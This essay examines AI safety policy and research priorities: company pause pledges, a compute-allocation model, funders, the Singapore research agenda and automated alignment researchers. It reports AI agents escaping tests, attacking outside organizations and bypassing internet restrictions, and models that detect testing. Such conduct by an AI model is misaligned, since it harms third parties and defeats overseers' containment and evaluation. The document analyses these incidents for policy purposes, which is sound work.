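In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy makes the decision to pause depend on rivals' progress, and a laboratory in either table would have reason to adopt it. It also departs from the usual meaning of a safety threshold, since a model doesn't become safer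 when a competitor builds something similar.

That summer both leading American companies paused some of their work anyway. In July OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company stopped some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organizations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

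These pauses show that a company can stop for several weeks while its rivals keep working, but they are poor evidence that it could stop for a year. They also provide little evidence about which table applies, because both companies were responding to their own accidents and neither made its pause conditional on the other's.

A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to accepting the evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

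Companies in the second race would probably say this, but so would companies in the first, since a company that hopes to win alone also wants its rivals to slow down. The two companies agreed to the least demanding of the three steps, and a promise to train more slowly would have been better evidence of their preferences. The evaluators could still provide the assurance that is missing in the second race if they can see how fast a company is training its models and are allowed to tell others. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic and implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, according to ETV Bharat. In either race, if one large company keeps going, the others have a reason to do the same.

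The US government could change the payoffs with a law, but it has refused to slow the industry down. The Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) reports the president's position, and days earlier he had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". On the day of that vow, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The administration has also made AI part of its own research plans through the Genesis Mission, so slowing the industry would mean slowing something it wants. Its refusal does the most damage if the companies are in the first race, where they need someone to enforce an agreement. In the second race they could manage without a law if antitrust rules let competitors agree on a pace.

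### The case for continuing and the case for slowing

The strongest argument for continuing capability research is that a delay could mean deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Creating mirror bacteria had no comparable expected benefit. In Gan's model, a company that halved the share of compute it gives to capability research would finish developing advanced AI about four months later. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, that delay would result in about 340,000 deaths.

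Stopping may also be risky. Gan cites work by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can lower the total risk if standing still is also dangerous. For example, a world with engineered diseases and no good defences against them might be safer if it got through that period quickly.

Rivals abroad make the argument stronger, because no government can impose a law on both the United States and China. If the more careful side slows down alone, it may lose the lead that would have let it negotiate rules or work on safety. Someone who thinks American companies are more careful than Chinese ones, and that Chinese companies are close behind, can reasonably conclude that a unilateral pause would increase the danger. All three parts of that judgment could be wrong, but one can at least check how close the Chinese companies are. The AI Futures Project,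 a forecasting group, puts the lead at about a year in its worked example.

The case for slowing down starts from how much could be lost. If losing control of AI would kill everyone, the four-month delay would save more lives in expectation than the 340,000 lost to it, as long as it reduced the probability of that outcome by more than about one in 23,000. One can object, as with mirror bacteria, that a large enough imagined loss would justify stopping anything, but the danger is less speculative than it was a few years ago, since companies have had to halt training because their systems attacked other people's computers. Those attacks were a long way from a loss of human control, but they show that the developers could not reliably contain their systems.

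Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. Amodei wants to use it for safety research. If companies use it to stockpile chips, the next generation of models may arrive faster after the pause. A country with a year's lead would be able to slow down somewhat and still stay ahead, so competition with foreign rivals is a much better reason to limit the pause than to go at full speed.

### Who should give up compute for safety

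AI companies use a great deal of compute to serve customers, but most proposals to slow AI development consider only the choice between speed and safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether extra compute for safety should come from serving customers or from capability research.

His model covers one company during an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The company starts by devoting 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator wants to minimize the probability of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control. Customers may lose only a limited amount of service, and no milestone may arrive more than 12 months late.

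Write F for the level of capability, x for the share of compute in capability research and K for total compute. Capability then grows at the rate

φ(F) × √(xK)

where φ(F) rises with capability because better models speed up research. Halving x therefore cuts the speed to 71%, and growing compute shortens the resulting delay. The risk of catastrophe per month is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of spending a month with a model of that capability, k is the danger of each further gain in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The monthly risks over the period add up to H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Safety knowledge accumulates with time and compute. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only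 about a fifth.

Gan takes his 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's worked example. He says that his results show what such judgments imply, so they should not be quoted as forecasts.

Moving a percentage point of compute into safety produces the same direct gain whatever the compute was used for before. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each milestone, which makes the reduction in risk 25% larger at the starting point of the comparison. But the delay means that customers wait longer for better models and that capability research takes longer to end and free its compute.

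The answer therefore depends on what happens to that compute when development is complete. If all of it can serve customers at once, their share rises to 95%, so a delay means much more lost service. Taking compute from customers then reduces risk by 0.084 per unit of lost service, compared with 0.062 for taking it from capability research. If none of it can serve customers, a delay means much less lost service, and taking compute from capability research reduces risk more, by 0.111 per unit compared with 0.084. The two options are equal when the customer share after completion is 63.5%.

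### How much safety the compute buys

In the main calculations, customers may lose up to about two months' worth of the period's average services. Within that limit, a constant shift of compute from customers to safety raises safety's share to 14.8% and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. If more than a third of all compute instead goes to safety at the start and the share then falls, the probability drops to 51%, without delaying any capability. If the probability before any shift is 25% rather than 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Customers lose less when the safety work is done early, because models are weaker and compute is scarcer, and the results protect everything that comes later.

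Under this limit, plans with flexible timing gain at most another 0.91 percentage points if they can also cut capability research. The cuts matter more when larger sacrifices are allowed. If customers may lose 69% of the services they would have received during the period, the best plans tested reach 21% when freed compute can serve customers and 15% when it can't. None of these plans delays a milestone by more than about five months, well within the 12-month lead. In this model, at least, a rival a year behind is no reason to reject the plans that reduce risk most.

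It is hard to tell where actual companies should get the compute. If capability research takes up more than 64% of a company's compute, it is the better source regardless of how much customers can use. Gan cites financial filings implying that at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which suggests that the compute should come from research. But that figure includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64%. Estimates for OpenAI fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, crossing the 64% threshold.

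The answer also depends on how quickly the benefit of extra compute to customers shrinks as they get more. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity, and he calls this curvature "a choice about how services are valued, not an estimate". If the value grows with the fourth root, the compute should come from capability research even when customers can use all the freed compute. If it grows with the three-quarters power, the compute should come from customers even when they can use none of it. A regulator will therefore take compute from research if they think the first hour of AI help matters far more than the tenth, and from customers if they value the hours almost equally.

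A more important but less obvious judgment is that every plan in the model has to complete the development of AI that outperforms the best experts, within 12 months of the original date. The regulator can choose who bears the burden of safety and when, but can't decide to stop. This is a reasonable way to isolate the question about compute, but the model can't support a claim that development has to continue, because it assumes so. In the 75% scenario, the best plan under the smaller limit still leaves about an even chance of losing control, and a regulator facing those odds would surely want to know what would be lost by stopping.

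Safety research can also speed up capability research, for instance when a better way of supervising a model makes the model more useful. Gan tested how much worse a regulator does by fixing the shares before knowing how safety research works. If safety work doesn't advance capability, the loss is at most 0.28 percentage points of risk in the cases he compared under his standard assumptions. If it does, the loss is much larger, reaching 5.9 points in the worst case with the smaller limit on lost services and full use of the freed compute. Knowing beforehand whether safety work has this side effect would eliminate that 5.9-point loss, but knowing whether safety research is unusually unproductive wouldn't reduce it.

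## Choosing among problems in AI safety research

In Gan's model, safety research is a single activity with one share of the compute. In practice, it ranges from stopping image generators that undress people in photographs to working out whether a future system would resist being switched off. So two people who both want more money for AI safety can disagree about almost every project to fund.

Funders may disagree about which harms are worst, or about whose harms should come first. Even if they agree on both, their forecasts may differ. Suppose a research programme takes six years, and its results are useful only if they arrive before AI outperforms the best human experts. A funder who thinks there is a 70% chance of such AI within six years expects 30% of the programme's potential value. One who puts the chance at 20% expects 80% of it, and so has more than twice as much reason to fund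 it.

### Who pays for the research and who does it

The table gives figures for some large philanthropic funders from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Many of them are best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion, for all catastrophic risks | Preventing catastrophes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | Biological and cyber defences, model safety, effects on young people |
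| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Advising large donors, plus a fund for frontier AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Extinction risk, including ways to restrict AI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and governance in Asia and Europe |

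Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. It supplied about 72% of the funding Manifund lists for 2025, although some money is counted twice because funders also give through each other. Many research groups depend on it. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that Epoch, which tracks AI progress, received $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone. Coefficient is also a principal supporter of FAR.AI, a nonprofit laboratory that secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Most of the large funders look for grantees themselves rather than invite applications, so a researcher whose topic doesn't interest them has few places to apply.

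The field was much smaller a few years ago. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that effective altruists, members of a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The overview counts only research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction. It would exclude a study of biased hiring software, so even adding up the funding involves a judgment about which harms count as AI safety problems.

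Manifund's figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Companies also pay for some outside work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Universities do much of the published research, with support from funders such as Schmidt Sciences.

Several of these funders have financial interests in the industry they want to make safe. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June 2026 it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Coefficient invests in some AI companies and by default donates the shares to a malaria charity, so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

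### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists often compare problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. In its usual form, the method splits the good that an extra dollar does into three ratios:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The ratios on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose that solving one percentage point of a problem does 10 units of good, and that 1% more resources would solve another 0.1 percentage points. If the problem now gets $50 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 2% increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 2 = 2 units of good. If it got $100 million, the same $1 million would be a 1% increase and would do 1 unit.

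The percentages cancel, which leaves the value of the next dollar, or vf′(x) in the allocation formula. Neglectedness therefore matters because returns usually diminish, not as a merit in itself. The calculation with $100 million assumes that tractability stays the same as the field grows, which is true only if returns are logarithmic. If a field needs 20 people before it can achieve anything, the next dollar may do less good in a field of two people than in one of 30.

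Value judgments enter mostly through the first ratio, since someone has to decide how much good it would do to solve each problem. Some also enter through the third. Even if everyone's budget stays the same, AI safety is less neglected if it includes work on biased or intrusive AI than if it includes only work on extinction.

A problem can also be neglected for reasons that apply to only one donor. Coefficient Giving says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it can typically point outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety funding of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. By Peirce's rule, Good Ventures should move its own money to those grants until the gap closes. It doesn't, partly because it is badly placed to support certain areas and organizations. Coefficient is trying to recruit donors, so it has a motive to find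 a large gap, but the explanation is plausible.

### Two funders who agree on the facts

Suppose two funders are comparing two projects that cost $1 million each. The first would develop tests that catch chatbots encouraging suicidal users, and it would prevent 100 deaths. The second would study how to detect AI systems that deceive their overseers, and it would lower the probability of human extinction by one in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that would prevent 80 deaths in expectation. Both funders accept these numbers, which are invented.

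The first funder counts only the deaths of people now alive, so she prefers the chatbot tests, by 100 to 80. The second funder thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, because it would also prevent all future generations. He therefore values the second project at 800 and ranks it first. In the method's terms, the two projects are equally tractable and neglected, and the funders disagree only about importance.

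More evidence about chatbots or deception could lead these two funders to agree only if it changed the numbers a lot, which it easily might. If the second project lowers the risk by only one in a billion, its value to the second funder falls to 80 and he should switch to the chatbot tests. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so his ranking is much less secure than hers. The weakness in her position is that she has to explain why the end of humanity would be no worse than the deaths it involves.

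### The Singapore Consensus

The two funders could look for research that both would support, which is roughly what the Singapore Consensus does for the whole field. Singapore held a first conference on AI safety research priorities in April 2025 and a second in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the second, including academics and staff of AI companies and government institutes. The organizers based their draft on the 2025 document, the International AI Safety Report and other research agendas. They sent it to a steering committee and all participants, and revised it over several rounds to keep the points of broad agreement.

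The 2026 agenda divides technical research into four areas:

- **Risk assessment:** measuring how likely and how severe the harms of a system are.
- **Development:** specifying what a system should do, building it that way and verifying the result.
- **Control:** monitoring systems after deployment and intervening when something goes wrong.
- **Societal resilience:** preparing for the failures and misuse that the other three don't prevent.

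Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because misuse and malfunctions had increased. The agenda also emphasizes three developments of the past year. Misuse has grown, especially in cyberattacks and sexual images made without consent. Models that anyone can download are only about 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and users can remove their safeguards. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

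For policymakers, the agenda groups its priorities under seven headings: cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health, AI agents in the economy, downloadable models, and loss of control. The breadth of this list shows that people from rival companies and countries can agree on a lot. But it is easy to agree that all seven deserve research, because nobody has to give anything up. The agenda doesn't specify whether the next $10 million should go to child safety or loss of control, which a funder would have to decide.

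The search for consensus also affects what is on the list. The organizers highlight research that competitors can share with little disadvantage to themselves, which is a sensible way to get them to cooperate. This approach gives less prominence to research that one party would dislike, however valuable. Policy research is out of scope, including questions such as how to enforce a limit on training. Discrimination and job losses are not among the seven headings. The agenda also presents safety as a way to let people adopt AI with confidence, a goal that someone who thinks society is adopting AI too quickly would not accept.

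The participants concede that more research isn't always what is needed. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that the main obstacle in child safety is getting companies to adopt common standards. Even one of the worst harms can therefore be a poor research priority.

### Ranking projects in AI security

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, did produce a ranking, for the narrower field of protecting AI systems from attack and containing those that might attack others. They began with five interviews and a list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas, and then scored the resulting 68 projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the existing efforts they could find.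 Cost-effectiveness is then

average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

This resembles the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, with effort in place of tractability. The last factor divides credit equally among all the efforts, so a project with nine predecessors gets a tenth of the value, which is the average return rather than the marginal one. If nine good groups are already writing the same standard, a tenth group probably adds much less than a tenth of the value.

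Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the importance scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how they had described the scores to the experts. Suppose ten experts all give project A a 4, while three give project B a 5 and seven give it a 3. On the original scale, A has the higher average, 4.0 to 3.6. After the conversion, B has the higher average, 30.7 to 10. The conversion favours projects that a few people consider vital over those that everyone considers very useful. That may be right for a field concerned with disasters, but it is a value judgment, much like the weights in the CHNRI method.

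The two rankings were very different. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance, with a score of 46.9, but scored only 0.18 in cost-effectiveness. A hub for security guidance and training materials scored 8.75 in importance but ranked first in cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, because it would be easy to set up and hardly anyone was doing it. Gekker and colleagues report that only two areas were in both top tens, protocols for auditing AI companies and a risk management framework for AI agents. But the framework was 11th in importance by their own scores, so only the auditing protocols were in both.

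A funder who wants many small improvements and one who wants a few decisive ones would thus choose almost entirely different projects from the same exercise. The second funder also has to ask whether the experts could tell which projects were decisive, since a score of 5 from just one or two of the 14 people can greatly change a project's ranking.

Some of the paper's authors also work for companies whose business is in both areas. Three authors, two of them founders, work at Irregular, which sells security audits and helped design the method. Another is a co-founder of Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses these ties, and RAND, which employs several other authors, asked independent reviewers to check for bias. The ties don't show that the rankings are wrong, because people often start companies to work on problems they consider important. But the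 ties are a reason to repeat the exercise with other organizers and more than 14 experts.

### How far apart safety and ethics research are

Researchers who study biased, unfair or unaccountable AI usually call their field AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how much they work with AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. About 45% contained only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9% both.

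Roytburg and Miller then labelled each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers and looked at who had written papers together. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations were within the same group. A chain of five or fewer collaborations connected 17% of pairs consisting of a safety author and an ethics author, compared with 22% when the labels were shuffled at random.

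This is decent evidence of a divide, but the 83% exaggerates it. An author's label depends on the same papers that connect the author to others, so two people who have only published together get the same label, whatever they think of the other field. Shuffling the labels removes this effect along with any real preference, so comparing the results with shuffled labels can't separate the two. Also, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields, which doesn't fit well with a complete split between the fields.

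Roytburg and Miller also stress that cross-field contact depends on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the groups. The figure is still 53% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration doesn't depend on which field authors belong to.

AI ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent from work on harms that are already happening, mostly to people with little power, and postpones justice for them. Whether it takes money depends on what funders would otherwise support. Coefficient exists partly to prevent catastrophes, so if it didn't fund AI safety, it might well spend more on preventing pandemics than on making hiring software fairer. The argument is stronger for talent and political attention, because a doctoral student or a parliamentary committee could take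 up either subject.

Safety researchers reply that ethics research often yields demands, such as justice or inclusivity, that engineers can't turn into changes to a model. That is sometimes true, but it only shows that the remedy may lie outside the model, for instance in a law that lets people appeal an automated decision. Their better argument is that nobody can correct a mistake that ends human control, whereas society can correct a biased system and compensate its victims, however inadequately.

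The subjects also overlap more than the argument suggests. Researchers in both fields want to understand why a model gives the answers it does, and worry about how people can supervise systems they don't understand. The Singapore agenda includes current harm to children and to people in mental distress. Because "safety" no longer means only distant catastrophes, a funder who says it supports AI safety has said little about whose harms it puts first.

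### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

Some researchers would avoid much of this dispute by arguing that they have to work on what can be measured in today's models, because no other work can make progress. Recent work on automating safety research makes this argument more attractive. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had Claude look for ways weak models could supervise stronger ones. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, had already built an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and certain safety failures in language models.

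The most thorough test came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten ways models misbehave, including deception, flattery, power seeking, social bias and privacy violations. They said they chose failures of this kind because public benchmarks (standard tests) already exist, human researchers' time is the bottleneck, and automation is fairly safe when a test rather than a person's impression decides whether a fix works.

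For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small target model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score, and tried again. The score depended on how much of the gap to a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving results on only the easy benchmarks.

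The agents improved the models on all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap. The leading methods also beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they helped in almost every case in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

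Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each one, but the conditions favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On deception, six human proposals closed an average of 20% of the gap, while the agents closed 85%. The best human proposal came much closer, and Anthropic says Claude's best method did only 20% better. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

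The study shows that agents can now find decent fixes for failures that someone has already defined and learned to score. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they checked for lost ability only in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

### How scores may attract effort

In the study, an agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. A laboratory that wants visible progress will be tempted to give more computing power to problems whose solutions can be scored, and researchers who want to publish may follow. Funders have also favoured measurement. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* cites an analysis which found that 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in grants for technical AI safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. That figure is second-hand, and building benchmarks differs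 from working only on problems that already have them, because a new benchmark can let agents work on a problem they couldn't work on before.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, which leaves agents with nothing to improve against. They suggest training models to forecast new failures and turning the first few examples of a failure into a test. Anthropic, for example, writes in its assessment of the incidents in which its models attacked outside organizations that its pre-release audits had given it no warning of such severe misbehaviour. It has since added tests for this kind of misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules.

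Learning from an accident is reasonable if people can recover from it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that whether people can recover from failures is the main difference between safety and capability research. A developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can train it, test it and try again. Nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important just to see whether it misbehaves. Safety researchers therefore have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what they can infer from the results about the system they are worried about.

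Bowkis and colleagues call such judgments hard to supervise, because there is no clear standard for them and people make systematic mistakes. Agents trained to win human approval would tend to make the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. Combining results is also difficult, because tests can share errors, and a long list of good scores can then make a system look far safer than it is. If ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion. If all ten rely on the same false assumption, that chance could be nearly 10%.

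They also say that steering a body of research, including dividing resources between directions, is hard to supervise. An agent that is excellent at raising a score may be no better than anyone else at deciding which score is worth raising. In Chen and colleagues' study, people chose the ten failures.

### The case for working where there is feedback

The best argument for working on measurable problems is that research without feedback often goes wrong for a long time. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. Science has progressed despite such errors because people kept testing ideas and discarding those that failed. A safety researcher who works only on imagined future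 systems could spend ten years on a theory that is false or doesn't apply to the systems people build.

Feedback can even reveal some weaknesses in the measurements themselves. Chen and colleagues found that agents that worked on only one benchmark did not produce a fix that held elsewhere. Agents that worked on several benchmarks did, and better scores went along with better behaviour in the simulated conversations. So the scores measure more than the ability to pass one test, but good scores don't rule out failures that nobody has thought to test for.

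This is a strong argument for doing a lot of measurable work, but not for doing only measurable work. Suppose a failure with good benchmarks accounts for 10 percentage points of the risk of catastrophe. Each year of work by a team halves the remaining risk from that failure, so the first year removes 5 points, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Another failure has no benchmark, and a year's work on it removes 2 points in expectation, because most attempts lead nowhere. The team should spend two years on the measurable failure and then switch to the other. If agents can do those two years of work in a weekend, the team should switch right after that weekend.
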